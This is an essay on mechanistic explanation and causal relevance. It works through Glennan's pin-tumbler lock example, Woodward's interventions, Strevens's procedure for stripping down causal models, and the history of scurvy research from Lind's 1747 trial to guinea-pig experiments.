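# Mechanistic explanation and the causal relevance of properties

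## What is a mechanism, and when is a property causally relevant?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what something does by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts fit together. For example, physiologists explain the circulation of the blood by describing how the heart pumps it, valves stop it from flowing backwards and vessels carry it round the body. Much of biology, neuroscience and medicine consists of such explanations. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers of science called the "new mechanists" has tried to say what a mechanism is and why describing one counts as an explanation.

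Anything that causes something else has many properties, and most of them make no difference to the effect. A cough has a loudness, a pitch and a duration, and it happens in a particular room on a particular day. If the cough wakes somebody, perhaps only the loudness mattered. An experiment can often show which property made the difference without showing why. The philosopher Stuart Glennan has argued that the causal relevance of properties should be studied together with mechanisms, because a mechanism's organisation determines which properties of its parts matter.

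### Parts, activities and organisation

Researchers proposed many definitions of "mechanism" in the first decade of this work. Most of the field has since settled on a minimal one, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). On this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised in such a way that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and what belongs to it depends on that phenomenon.

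Glennan (2011), in *Singular and General Causal Relations*, works through the example of a toilet cistern in detail. The phenomenon is that the tank empties into the bowl when someone pulls the handle, and then refills. The handle pulls a chain, which opens a flapper valve at the bottom of the tank, and water runs out. As the water level falls, the flapper closes and a float drops, opening a second valve that lets fresh water in. Because the flapper is now shut, the tank fills until the rising float closes the inlet valve.

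No part of the cistern can do this by itself. The parts can do it together because of their organisation, meaning their arrangement in space, time and causal order. The flapper has to sit at the bottom of the tank and the float has to ride on the water. The flapper must close before the tank can fill. The float has to act on the inlet valve, because if it were connected to nothing, its movement would have no effect.

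The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a sandpile to explain the philosopher William Wimsatt's distinction between mechanisms and aggregates. The pile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, so it does not depend on organisation of this sort. It stays the same if someone swaps two similar grains or rakes the pile into another shape, and each new grain adds only its own mass. The cistern, by contrast, stops working if someone swaps the float and the flapper. A second flapper valve does not make it flush twice as well, and the same parts loose in a bucket do not flush at all. But the distinction is really between properties, because the cistern's weight is also a simple sum, while its flushing depends on how its parts are organised.

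The minimal definition is deliberately broad. A mechanism need not serve a purpose or work regularly, so a chain of events that happens only once can qualify. "Responsible for" can also be read in more than one way. Explaining how children become able to recall past episodes means describing what produced the ability over years of development, while explaining how people store such memories means describing what goes on inside a system that already has the ability. Both explanations describe mechanisms, and much confusion comes from giving one when the other was asked for.

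### From laws to mechanisms

The new mechanists were reacting to an older view, on which explanation works by means of laws. In the standard form that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave this view in 1948, to explain an event is to deduce a statement of it from general laws and a description of the initial conditions. But a valid deduction of this form can include facts that are irrelevant to the outcome. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, recalls two well-known cases. In the first, a sample of table salt dissolves in water, and the proposed explanation is that somebody had cast a dissolving spell on it, since all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. In the second, John Jones does not become pregnant, and the proposed explanation is that he regularly takes his wife's birth control pills, since no man who does so becomes pregnant. In both cases the generalisation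 is true and the conclusion follows, but neither the spell nor the pills explain the outcome.

Biologists also seem to manage well without laws. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) found few uses for the traditional idea of a universal law in neurobiology or molecular biology. They point out that no law covers how proteins bind to regions of DNA, yet biologists explain a good deal by describing that binding.

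Wesley Salmon, who had long criticized accounts of explanation that let in irrelevant facts, proposed in 1984 that to explain an event is to show how it fits into a network of causal processes. His test for a causal process was whether it can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball passes because it keeps its scuff as it flies. A spot of laser light sweeping across a wall fails because a filter that dims the spot at one place does not dim it further along. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) described how scientists find mechanisms by breaking a system into parts and assigning each part a job. In 1996 Glennan gave what was arguably the first explicit definition of a mechanism, as a complex system whose parts interact "according to direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues objected to the appeal to laws and wanted the definition to include activities, such as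 binding, diffusing and opening, as well as the things that engage in them.

These writers had different aims. In *Three Kinds of New Mechanism*, Levy distinguishes a thesis about causation (causes and effects are connected by mechanisms), a thesis about explanation (to explain is to describe parts and their organisation), and advice about research (some systems are best studied by taking them apart). A writer can accept one without another. Carl Craver, a leading defender of mechanistic explanation, rejects the mechanistic theory of causation. Glennan holds the theses about causation and explanation, and needs both for the claim that organisation makes properties relevant.

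Signalling between nerve cells, an example from Machamer and colleagues, shows how a mechanism depends on the properties of its parts. One cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, changing the voltage across that cell's membrane. The molecules can bind because of their structure and the distribution of their electric charge. The explanation leaves out most of their many other properties, and we need an account of what justifies leaving them out.

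### Production and causal relevance

A good place to begin is the form of a causal claim. Glennan (2010), in *Mechanisms, Causes, and the Layered Model of the World*, proposes this one:

*Event c causes event e in virtue of properties P.*

The properties may belong to either of the two events, or to the background conditions in which they happen.

Suppose that Bob coughs and Carol wakes up. The first event caused the second in virtue of the cough's loudness. Someone who knows only that the cough woke Carol doesn't know how it did so, because it could instead have woken her by landing something nasty on her shoulder. The relevant properties need not all belong to the cause. The sensitivity of Carol's ears is also relevant, because the same cough would have left her asleep if she had been a little deafer. Relevant properties can also belong to the surroundings, as when a campfire sets a forest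 alight in virtue of low humidity and high wind.

The formula combines two relations that are easy to run together. The first half concerns production. One event produces another when a continuous chain of processes leads from the one to the other, as sound travels from Bob to Carol's ear and sets off further events there. Production is a matter of what actually happened. The "in virtue of" clause concerns causal relevance, which is a matter of what would have happened had things been otherwise. Glennan (2008), in *Productivity, relevance and natural selection*, spells this out. A fact is causally relevant to an event if, had the fact not held, the event

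- would not have occurred, or
- would have been more likely or less likely to occur.

Where both sides are quantities, the test is whether a different value of the one would have meant a different value of the other.

Production and relevance usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. When a firing squad shoots a prisoner, one soldier's bullet may produce the fatal wound yet make no difference to whether the prisoner dies, because the other bullets would have been enough. When a driver fails to brake and hits the car in front, the failure to brake makes a difference to whether the crash happens but does not produce it, because the failure is not an event and no process leads from it to the crash. The car's forward motion produces the crash. Glennan's view seems to have changed. In the 2008 paper, he holds that an event that produces an effect is always relevant to that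 effect, and the firing squad example, from the 2011 paper, is a counterexample to this claim.

People can also know about one relation while ignorant of the other. Investigators of an outbreak of vomiting and diarrhoea might compare what the victims ate and trace the illness to food from a single source. They would then know what produced the illness in each case, but not which property of the food was responsible, such as a strain of bacteria or an inorganic contaminant. In contrast, there is very good reason to believe that smoking raises the probability of lung cancer, and so that it was relevant when a particular smoker fell ill, but nobody can identify the cigarettes or events that started that smoker's cancer. Glennan takes these cases to show that the two relations are distinct. They are perhaps better evidence about knowledge than about causation, since a person can know only part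 of a single fact. The firing squad and driver examples are stronger evidence that the relations are distinct.

### The chalked cue

Even a full account of production, one that traces every process from cause to effect, need not identify which properties are causally relevant. Hitchcock devised an example to show this.

A pool player rubs blue chalk on the tip of a cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The chalk leaves a blue spot on the cue ball. On Salmon's theory, the causal history is that the cue hits the cue ball, the cue ball rolls, the cue ball hits the eight ball, and the eight ball rolls into the pocket. This history is accurate, but it does not show that the cue ball's momentum, rather than its blue spot, explains why the eight ball went in.

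Identifying the properties that make the rolling ball a causal process does not tell us which of its properties are causally relevant. By Salmon's test, a process is causal if it can carry a mark, and the ball carried both the spot and the momentum from the cue to the point of collision, so both pass. Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities, which rules out the colour. But the rolling ball carries angular momentum and electric charge as well as linear momentum, and only the linear momentum explains where the eight ball ended up.

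Salmon could also have appealed to statistics. Men who take birth control pills become pregnant exactly as often as men who do not, which correctly implies that the pills are irrelevant. By 1984, however, Salmon no longer thought that causal relevance could consist in statistics, and Hitchcock could not find a clear role for them in the theory. Hitchcock suggested that physical connections and differences in probability might together constitute relevance. So the example shows that a theory of processes needs a supplement, not that it should be abandoned. The supplement has to involve what would have happened otherwise, since the eight ball would still have gone in without the blue spot.

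Glennan cautions that chalking the cue may well have affected the shot, since chalk makes the tip less slippery and lets players put spin on the ball. The colour left on the ball could not have affected it. Relevance therefore attaches to particular properties, and it also depends on the outcome being explained. If the puzzle were why the eight ball has a blue smudge on it, the chalk on the cue ball would be relevant.

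### Intervention and invariance

Claims about what would have happened if things had been different need constraints, because things could have been different in many ways. James Woodward, a philosopher who has done much to connect causation with experiment, constrains them with two notions, one of which is intervention. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) defines an intervention as a change to one variable, made so that it can affect the outcome only through that variable.

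For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on storms, so low readings and storms go together. Lowering the pressure to lower the reading would not test whether the reading itself affects the weather, since the drop in pressure would bring on a storm anyway. Woodward instead imagines using a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then nailing the dial in that position. Over many repetitions, the readings are unrelated to the pressure, and the association between readings and storms disappears. This shows that the reading was never a cause of the storms.

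The definition of an intervention excludes two kinds of bad experiment. In one, the manipulation is correlated with some other cause of the outcome, as when the experimenter alters the pressure. In the other, the manipulation affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a useless drug that seems to work because receiving treatment makes patients feel better. A natural event that meets the conditions also counts as an intervention.

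Woodward's other notion is invariance, the range of changes over which a relation between cause and effect continues to hold. For example, doubling the weight on a spring doubles how far it stretches. This relation holds under many interventions on the weight, but fails when the load is heavy enough to deform the spring permanently. The association between barometer readings and storms fails as soon as someone intervenes on the dial.

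Invariance comes in degrees, which makes it useful outside physics. A relation can have exceptions, or hold only within limits, and still show how the outcome would change if the cause were changed. For Woodward, that is enough for the relation to explain the outcome, whether or not anyone would call it a law. The rule about salt and spells is true without exception, but it doesn't show how to stop salt from dissolving.

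The definition may seem circular, since to intervene on something is to cause it to change. Woodward concedes that it cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. But to establish that nailing the dial is an intervention, we have to know about the nail, the dial and the air pressure, not whether the dial affects the weather, which is what we are trying to find out.

The more serious disagreement is over whether the results of interventions are only evidence of causal relevance or also define it. An anonymous referee objected that seeing whether an outcome changes under an intervention is a good way to discover a cause, but does not capture what it is to be one. Woodward replied that nobody has an independent account of what it is to be one. Glennan thinks that mechanisms provide such an account. On his view, the organisation and operation of a mechanism make certain properties relevant,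 as the pins inside a lock make the shape of a key matter, and experiments reveal which properties those are. For example, trials could establish that loud coughs wake Carol and quiet ones do not. But loudness would have been relevant even without the trials, and they would not show what about her hearing and sleep makes it relevant.

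## How does a mechanism's organisation decide which properties matter?

Glennan's main argument that organisation makes properties relevant uses the example of an ordinary door lock. When someone turns the right key, the lock opens, and Glennan holds that it opens in virtue of the key's shape and rigidity. The key also has a colour, a weight and a handle, and is made of a particular metal. The parts of the lock explain why shape and rigidity matter when these other properties do not.

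### Inside a pin-tumbler lock

*Cryptology and Physical Security* (Blaze 2002) describes the pin-tumbler lock, by far the most common kind on doors that need reasonable security. A metal cylinder with a slot for the key sits inside a casing, and the lock opens when the cylinder turns. A row of holes runs from the casing down into the cylinder. Each hole contains a stack of pins with a spring pressing down on them. When no key is in the slot, a pin in each stack lies partly in the casing and partly in the cylinder, so the cylinder cannot turn.

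The key has a row of cuts along one edge, one for each stack. As the key slides in, it pushes the stacks up, and the depth of each cut determines how far its stack rises. Every stack has a gap where one pin ends and the next begins. If the gap is level with the boundary between the cylinder and the casing, which locksmiths call the shear line, the stack no longer blocks the cylinder. If the cut is too deep, the stack rises too little and the upper pin blocks the cylinder, and if it is too shallow, the stack rises too far and the lower pin does. The cylinder turns only when every stack has a gap at the shear line.

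We can work out from this arrangement which properties of the key matter. The depth of each cut matters because it sets the height of a stack. Rigidity matters because the key has to push against the springs and then turn the cylinder, and a rubber key would bend. But once a key is stiff enough to do both, making it stiffer changes nothing.

A key's colour does not matter, because no part of the lock responds to it. The handle stays outside the lock, so its shape does not matter as long as someone can grip it. The metal affects the lock only by making the key stiff, so brass and steel keys with the same cuts both work. Philosophers dispute, however, whether the key's shape or its microscopic structure causes the lock to open.

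The cross-section of the blade is relevant because it has to fit the slot, but its relevance is less obvious because all keys for the same type of lock share it. As *DeepKey* (2018), a paper on computer vision, explains, only the cuts distinguish these keys from one another. Someone who compared only keys of that type would never see the cross-section make a difference.

Other properties matter in other locks. Some contain magnetic pins, which magnets in the key move into place, so it matters how the key is magnetised. Some ancient wooden locks opened whenever the key lifted the pins high enough, so the key's height at each pin mattered only up to a threshold, as rigidity does for a modern lock.

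### One condition for each pin

Suppose a lock has five pin stacks and its maker cuts keys to six depths, numbered from 1 for the shallowest to 6 for the deepest. Both numbers are within the ranges Blaze gives as typical, which are four to seven pins and four to ten depths. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 ways to choose the five depths. The number of usable keys may be a little lower, because some designs do not allow a very deep cut next to a very shallow one.

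Banyasad and Cox, in *Integrating design synthesis and assembly of structured objects*, state the rule for opening exactly. We can describe a key by its five depths, *b*₁ to *b*₅, and a lock by five sets, *C*₁ to *C*₅. Each set contains the depths that bring a gap in that stack to the shear line. The key opens the lock if and only if

*bᵢ belongs to Cᵢ, for every i from 1 to 5.*

In the simplest lock, each stack has one gap, so each set contains one depth. If those depths are 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3, only the key 24153 opens the lock.

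The rule shows which properties are relevant. Among keys that fit the slot and are stiff enough, only the depths of the cuts determine whether a key opens the lock. Changing any one cut of key 24153 to any of the five other depths gives 25 different keys, and none of them opens the lock, because each leaves one stack blocking the cylinder. The depth of every cut is therefore causally relevant to the opening, since the lock would have stayed shut if any one of them had been different.

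The rule also shows how the cuts depend on one another. If a key has two wrong cuts, correcting one makes no difference, because the other still keeps the lock shut. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about pins picks keys at random and recuts the third cut of each to see whether the result changes. It can change only if the other four cuts are right, which is true of one key in 6⁴ = 1,296, so the experimenter could test hundreds of keys and find no sign that the third cut matters. Somebody who knows about the pins can tell that it matters and why such tests would rarely show it.

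### A second key and a missing pin

Suppose next that a locksmith gives every stack a second gap, so that key 51426, which differs from 24153 at all five cuts, also opens the lock. Locksmiths do this to set up master keys, which open many doors that each have their own key.

The five sets are now {2, 5}, {4, 1}, {1, 4}, {5, 2} and {3, 6}. A key can meet each condition in two ways, so 2⁵ = 32 keys open the lock, although the locksmith has cut only two. One of the other thirty is 21123, which takes its first, third and fifth cuts from the old key and the rest from the new one. Blaze reaches the same total for a five-pin lock that the keys 11111 and 44444 both open, and attributes it to the lack of "communication" among the pins. Each stack either blocks the cylinder or does not, whatever the other stacks are doing, so the five cuts need not all come from the same key.

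Trying the two existing keys would not reveal any of this. Blaze also describes an older way to let two keys open one lock, which is to fit two cylinders and connect them so that turning either one opens the lock. Suppose one cylinder takes key 24153 and the other takes 51426. Both keys work, as they do in the lock with extra gaps, but no others do, because 21123 and the other mixtures turn neither cylinder.

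The two locks therefore behave the same way with every key cut so far, but different properties matter in each. If someone changes the first cut of key 24153 from depth 2 to depth 5, the key still opens the lock with extra gaps but no longer opens the one with two cylinders. Whether the same change matters depends on how the pins are organised.

Removing a stack of pins has a similar effect. Suppose the locksmith removes the third stack from the original lock, which has one gap in each stack. Nothing in that position can now block the cylinder, so the third condition disappears and *C*₃ contains all six depths. The lock opens with key 24153 and with the five other keys that differ from it only at the third cut. The third cut of key 24153 has not changed, but its depth no longer matters. The depth of a cut is therefore relevant only within a lock that has a pin above that cut.

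### What makes the cuts relevant?

Glennan is partly replying to Carl Craver, who suggested that we understand the relevance of properties through the experiments we use to discover it. Glennan agrees that experiments would correctly identify which of the key's properties matter. Floppy keys and keys with other shapes would fail, while rigid keys with the right shape would work in a variety of materials. But he holds that the experiments only reveal relevance, which comes from the lock's organisation and operation.

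If this point is about experiments that people actually perform, it is clearly correct, since key 21123 would open the lock with extra gaps even if nobody ever cut that key. However, a defender of Craver could reply that relevance depends on the results of possible experiments, including trying key 21123. This reply seems right, and it narrows the disagreement, since Glennan also defines relevance by what would have happened otherwise.

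Philosophers still disagree about whether anything makes claims of causal relevance true. Glennan answers that a fact is relevant because changing it would change how the mechanisms that produce the event behave. Some philosophers hold instead that relevance is just the pattern of dependence itself. The lock gives some support to Glennan's answer, because when the locksmith removes a pin, the pattern changes and we can say what changed it.

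The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that when one event causes another, a causal law connects their properties. Glennan thinks this is usually true but misleading as an account of which properties matter, because laws outside fundamental physics only summarise what mechanisms do. For example, according to Mendel's law of independent assortment, offspring inherit different genes independently of each other. The law holds for genes on different chromosomes, or far apart on the same one, but fails for genes that lie close together. The arrangement of the genes explains both the law and its exceptions. Similarly, the generalisation that only key 24153 opens this lock stops being true if somebody removes a pin.

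Glennan makes an exception for fundamental physics, where there may be no further mechanism to explain why a property such as charge matters. If some properties are relevant without a mechanism, a critic can ask why the laws of physics do not also help explain the relevance of the cuts. I think they do, since the pins would not rise if metal did not push on metal. But those laws were the same before and after the locksmith removed the pin, so they cannot by themselves explain why the third cut mattered before and not after. The example shows that organisation is necessary for relevance in a case like this, not that it is sufficient.

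### Three theses

Glennan generalises from the lock to any mechanism we understand well. To describe how its parts interact, we have to mention some of their properties, such as the depth of a cut when we describe how the key lifts a pin. Glennan considers these properties relevant because changing them would change how the parts behave, and therefore how the whole mechanism behaves.

The last step does not follow, because a property can govern how two parts interact without every change in it affecting the outcome. In the lock with extra gaps, changing the key's first cut from depth 2 to depth 5 changes how far the first stack rises, but the lock still opens. We can use a good model to identify which properties could matter, but we then have to follow each change through the rest of the mechanism to see whether it affects the outcome.

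Glennan's discussion of the lock also contains three theses that need separate support:

- The organisation of a mechanism makes certain properties of its parts relevant.
- Knowing the organisation explains why those properties are relevant.
- Knowing the organisation lets us predict cases that nobody has tried.

The thesis about what makes properties relevant is about the lock itself, and would be true even if nobody had ever looked inside one. The missing pin is the best evidence for this thesis. The other two theses are about what people gain by looking inside.

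Somebody who tried all 7,776 keys in the original lock and wrote down the results would know that only 24153 works, and that changing any of its cuts stops it from working, but not why the cuts matter. They could use the list to predict correctly whether any of the keys opens the lock, so it is possible to predict what a mechanism will do without being able to explain it. But they could not use the list to work out which keys would open the lock after a locksmith had removed a pin or added a gap.

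Someone can also explain how a mechanism works without being able to predict what it will do. A locksmith who knows how pin-tumbler locks work, but has never seen inside a particular one, can explain why the cuts on a key matter but can't predict which key will open that lock. For that, the locksmith would need to know where the gaps are in each stack of pins. Glennan writes that understanding the parts and organisation lets us explain and predict why some keys work and others do not. For prediction, this understanding has to include the measurements of the particular lock as well as its general design.

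### Stripping down a causal model

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), offers a more exact way to get from a model to the relevant properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the procedure, which has roughly three steps:

1. Begin with a set of true statements that together entail the outcome, where the deduction follows the causal process that led to it.
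2. Remove any statement that the deduction does not need.
3. Replace each remaining statement with a less specific one, as long as the outcome still follows.

The factors that made a difference to the outcome are those that remain when nothing more can be removed without breaking the deduction. The test depends on what the deduction requires, not directly on what would have happened otherwise.

A detailed model of the original lock opening might state that the key is yellow, that it is brass, and that its first cut is 2.13 millimetres deep. The statement about colour can be removed, because the rest of the model still implies that the lock opens. "The key is brass" can become "the key is stiff enough to lift the pins and turn the cylinder". The measurement can become "the first cut is close enough to depth 2 to bring the gap to the shear line". But the model has to keep some statement about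 each of the five cuts. If the third pin stack is missing, the statement about the third cut can also be removed.

Strevens's procedure also handles the lock with extra gaps, the case that caused trouble for Glennan's general claim. It can replace "the first cut has depth 2" with "the first cut has depth 2 or depth 5", which captures both that the depth matters and that changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference. The procedure therefore identifies how much of a property the outcome depends on, which a list of the properties that govern interactions does not do.

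It is difficult to know when to stop removing detail from an explanation. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, considers a window that breaks because Suzy throws a rock at it. The rock's mass matters, but its colour hardly does. The window would also have broken if the rock had missed it while flying fast enough to cause a sonic boom. We could therefore replace "a rock hit the window" with the less specific "a rock hit the window or a sonic boom reached it", and the breaking would still follow. By the same reasoning, we could explain why a lock opened by saying that someone turned the right key or drilled out the cylinder. These are poor explanations, but the steps so far allow them.

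Strevens therefore adds a requirement of cohesion. The processes that a statement covers must be closely similar in terms of fundamental physics, and a rock hitting a window is not closely similar to a sonic boom. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Depth* describes the procedure as a search for the model with the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy. Making a model more general is worthwhile only until it starts to group unlike processes together.

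It is hard to say exactly what cohesion requires. In the lock with extra gaps, a first cut of depth 2 or 5 works, but the depths in between do not. If cohesion requires the cases covered by a statement to form an unbroken range, then "depth 2 or depth 5" is not cohesive, and we would need 32 separate explanations for the 32 keys. That seems wrong, because the pins work in the same way each time. If we describe what the keys do to the pins, all 32 cases look alike, since every stack has a gap at the shear line. So whether the cases cohere seems to depend on which stage of the process we compare.

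Hall argues that we should compare whole processes rather than their starting points. Someone could launch a projectile in two almost identical ways, so that in one case it hits and breaks the window, and in the other it misses but breaks the window with its sonic boom. These processes are very different even though the launches are similar. This suggests grouping the lock's 32 keys together, because they differ in shape but open the lock by the same kind of process. We still need a way to decide how similar two processes must be to be grouped together.

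The requirement also threatens explanations that scientists accept and that cover physically different cases. Strevens replies that an explanation can take part of the causal story for granted, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to putting that part in a black box. For instance, we can explain why a key opened a door by assuming that a turning cylinder draws back the bolt, without saying how. The parts in the box do not have to meet the requirement, but Strevens holds that the explanation would be deeper if it filled in the details.

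Hall calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect fundamental physics to supply the standard of similarity, and suggests looking at what people need in order to organise their knowledge. On this proposal, we should group causal processes in whichever way gives the most informative and widely applicable generalisations about a domain. This would make explanation depend partly on us, but I think it is compatible with the claim that organisation makes properties relevant regardless of who knows about it. Our interests might decide whether we should give one explanation for the 32 keys or several, but they could not change which keys open the lock.

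## What do experiments establish when the mechanism is unknown?

Scurvy causes bleeding gums, loose teeth and eventually death. Doctors could change what sailors ate and see who recovered, but until the 1930s nobody had identified the substance in food that cured the disease. The history of scurvy is therefore a good test of how much experiments can establish without knowledge of the mechanism.

### The logic of a controlled experiment

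Suppose a farmer divides a field into forty plots and tosses a coin for each one. The farmer spreads manure on the plots assigned heads, and later harvests more wheat from them than from the others. Soil, drainage and shade also differ between plots and affect the harvest, but the coin tosses don't depend on these, so on average they are the same in both groups. The manured plots could still have been better by luck, and the farmer can calculate how often luck alone would produce so large a difference. If it would do so very rarely, the manure probably raised the yield.

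Randomising deals with only one of the two faults that Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes, because the way the treatment is given may itself affect the outcome. If the farmer pulled up weeds while spreading the manure, the weeding might have raised the yield. Researchers who test drugs guard against a similar problem by giving the comparison group a dummy pill.

An experiment without either fault shows that changing one thing changes another, at least in these cases and over the range tested. Nobody has to know the mechanism. Glennan accepts this, and gives the example of establishing that socio-economic status affects scores on standardised tests without understanding how it does so. But the result is not very informative. Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, makes the same point about the claim that aspirin relieves headaches, which leaves out most of what we would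 like to know, such as the circumstances in which it works. The farmer's experiment leaves four questions open:

- Which property of the manure was responsible? It could have been the nitrogen, the potassium, or the straw, which helps soil to hold water.
- Over what range does the relation hold? Twice as much manure might raise the yield further, or make the wheat grow so tall that it falls over.
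- What does the relation depend on in the background? In a drought, the manure might have made no difference.
- Why does the relation hold? Weighing the harvest does not show how nitrogen in the soil leads to heavier ears of wheat.

The farmer could answer the first three questions with more experiments of the same kind, by spreading nitrogen alone, varying the amount, and repeating the experiment in dry years. Such experiments may not be able to answer the last question.

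### Twelve sailors on HMS Salisbury

In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy on board HMS Salisbury, which had been at sea for about eight weeks. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and ‘Dead Men’s Cloaths’*, estimates that Lind had 30 or 40 sick men to choose from. Lind picked twelve whose cases were as similar as possible, housed them together, fed them the same basic diet and gave each pair a different treatment. This table comes from Lind's description, reprinted by Hughes in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*.

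| Daily treatment for each man | Sour? | Laxative? |
|---|---|---|
| A quart of cider | Yes | No |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid), 25 drops three times a day | Yes | No |
| Vinegar, two spoonfuls three times a day | Yes | No |
| Half a pint of sea water | No | Yes |
| Two oranges and a lemon | Yes | Perhaps mildly |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with tamarind drinks | Yes | Yes |

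When the fruit ran out after six days, one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other had recovered enough to nurse the rest.

*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* repeats a common description of Lind's trial as the first randomised controlled trial, but there is no evidence that he randomised. According to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*, he did not state how he allocated the men. He also gave the sea water to two of the worst patients, so he did not choose that pair by chance.

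Randomising would have helped even with only twelve men. Suppose two of them were going to recover whatever they took. If Lind had drawn lots, the chance of both ending up in the citrus pair would have been 1 in 66, and the chance of both ending up in the same pair, whatever its treatment, would have been 1 in 11. The first figure is probably fairer, because earlier writers had already recommended oranges and lemons. Without a random draw, neither figure applies, and we have to trust Lind's judgement that the cases were alike.

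Lind also had no untreated group. Hughes points out that the result therefore depended on which remedies Lind chose. The preacher John Wesley had published a list of eleven remedies two years earlier, and six of them, including nettle juice and orange pulp, would almost certainly have worked. If Lind had tested those six, every pair would have recovered and he would have found no difference between them.

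The ship's records raise further doubt about Lind's trial. Sutton found that the weekly roll-call lists at most one or two men as sick during the voyage, and usually none. Some historians have alleged that Lind made up the trial, but Sutton suggests that the Navy did not count scurvy as sickness. This is plausible but hard to confirm. The case for citrus fruit does not depend on the trial.

Lind's own book does not support the popular story that he proved citrus fruit cures scurvy and the Admiralty ignored him for over forty years. The trial takes up four of the book's 450 pages, and the James Lind Library finds little evidence that he ever clearly recommended lemon juice to the Admiralty. Lind thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion (*James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)*, 2002), and his text shows that he considered damp air its main predisposing cause (Hemilä, 2022, *A brief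 history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy*).

Lind even argued that a lack of fruit and vegetables was not the only cause of scurvy. He wrote that people in parts of the Scottish Highlands had no greens for five or six months of the year, yet scurvy was not common there. The trial could not settle this question because it compared treatments for men who were already ill. A treatment can relieve a disease without supplying something whose absence caused it, as aspirin does with a headache.

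### From lemons to limes

The Navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in 1795. Chick reports in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810. Lemon juice was probably the main reason for such a large fall, although the figures don't come from a controlled experiment and other things about naval life changed over those decades. The Navy had nearly eliminated scurvy without knowing how lemon juice works, or even which ingredient was responsible.

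Not knowing the ingredient caused trouble whenever someone tried to preserve or replace the fruit. Lind recommended boiling orange or lemon juice down to a syrup, which he thought would keep for years. Hughes followed his instructions with 25 oranges and measured the vitamin C, now known to be the ingredient that prevents scurvy. Half of it was gone when the syrup was ready, and 87% was gone after 28 days in storage. Because boiling had reduced the juice to a tenth of its volume, a spoonful of the four-week-old syrup still contained slightly more vitamin C than a spoonful of fresh juice, so the James Lind Library overstates the loss when it claims that the syrup contained practically none. But the syrup was losing the vitamin quickly, and ships had to store it for months. It would have stayed sour, so anyone judging it by taste would not have noticed the loss.

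Many people thought sourness mattered. Alcademics' *Historical Info About Scurvy and the Confusion Between Lemons and Limes*, a popular account, notes that sailors often associated cures for scurvy with acidity. Lind's trial was already some evidence against this, because the men who took vinegar and sulphuric acid did not recover as those who ate the fruit did. But if acid cured scurvy, there was no reason to expect limes to be worse than lemons.

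Chick dates the Admiralty's switch from lemons to limes to about 1860. The popular account puts it soon after 1800 and explains it partly by the easy supply of limes from the West Indies. The confusion is understandable, because sailors called lemon juice "lime juice" even before the switch.

In 1850 HMS Investigator sailed to the Arctic with lemon juice, and its crew had very little scurvy during two hard years. An Arctic expedition in 1875 took lime juice instead, and many of its men had scurvy by the end of the first winter. An official inquiry could not explain why. Two expeditions differ in many ways, so the comparison alone does not show that the juice was responsible.

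*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) tested the juices on animals. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a diet that included 5 cubic centimetres of fresh lime juice a day, and recovered when the researchers replaced it with the same amount of lemon juice. The paper also notes that scurvy can take four to eight months to appear. A crew that got fresh food sooner could have drunk useless juice without anyone noticing that it didn't work.

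Meanwhile, the failures of lime juice had led doctors to doubt that fruit juice prevented scurvy at all, and some blamed tainted meat instead. On an Arctic expedition of 1894–97, a sledging party ate fresh bear meat, took no lime juice and stayed healthy, while men on the ship ate canned and salted meat, drank lime juice every day and developed scurvy. This seemed to support the tainted-meat theory, but it fits equally well with the view that fresh meat contains something that preserved meat and preserved lime juice lack. Nobody had yet done an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. According to BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge*, a naval surgeon on Robert Scott's 1911 expedition to the South Pole could not explain why there had been so little scurvy in Nelson's time.

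### Guinea pigs and a pure substance

In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Holst and Frolich, found a way to study scurvy in animals. *Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy* describes feeding 65 guinea pigs only grain or bread, with water. The animals died after 30 days on average. About 80% had visible bleeding in their tissues, and many had loose teeth and fragile bones. Pigeons on similar diets did not develop this disease, and whole grains did them little harm.

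To check that the disease was scurvy, the researchers gave other guinea pigs the same foods with fresh cabbage, apples, potatoes or lemon juice added. Bleeding around the ends of the ribs, common in animals fed grain alone, appeared in only 4 of these 25. But the nine that got lemon juice lived no longer than those without it. Grain lacks many nutrients, so the nine may have died of something else. During the First World War, researchers at the Lister Institute in London avoided this problem by adding milk heated until it no longer prevented scurvy. Their guinea pigs grew normally until scurvy set in, so the researchers could study it without also starving them.

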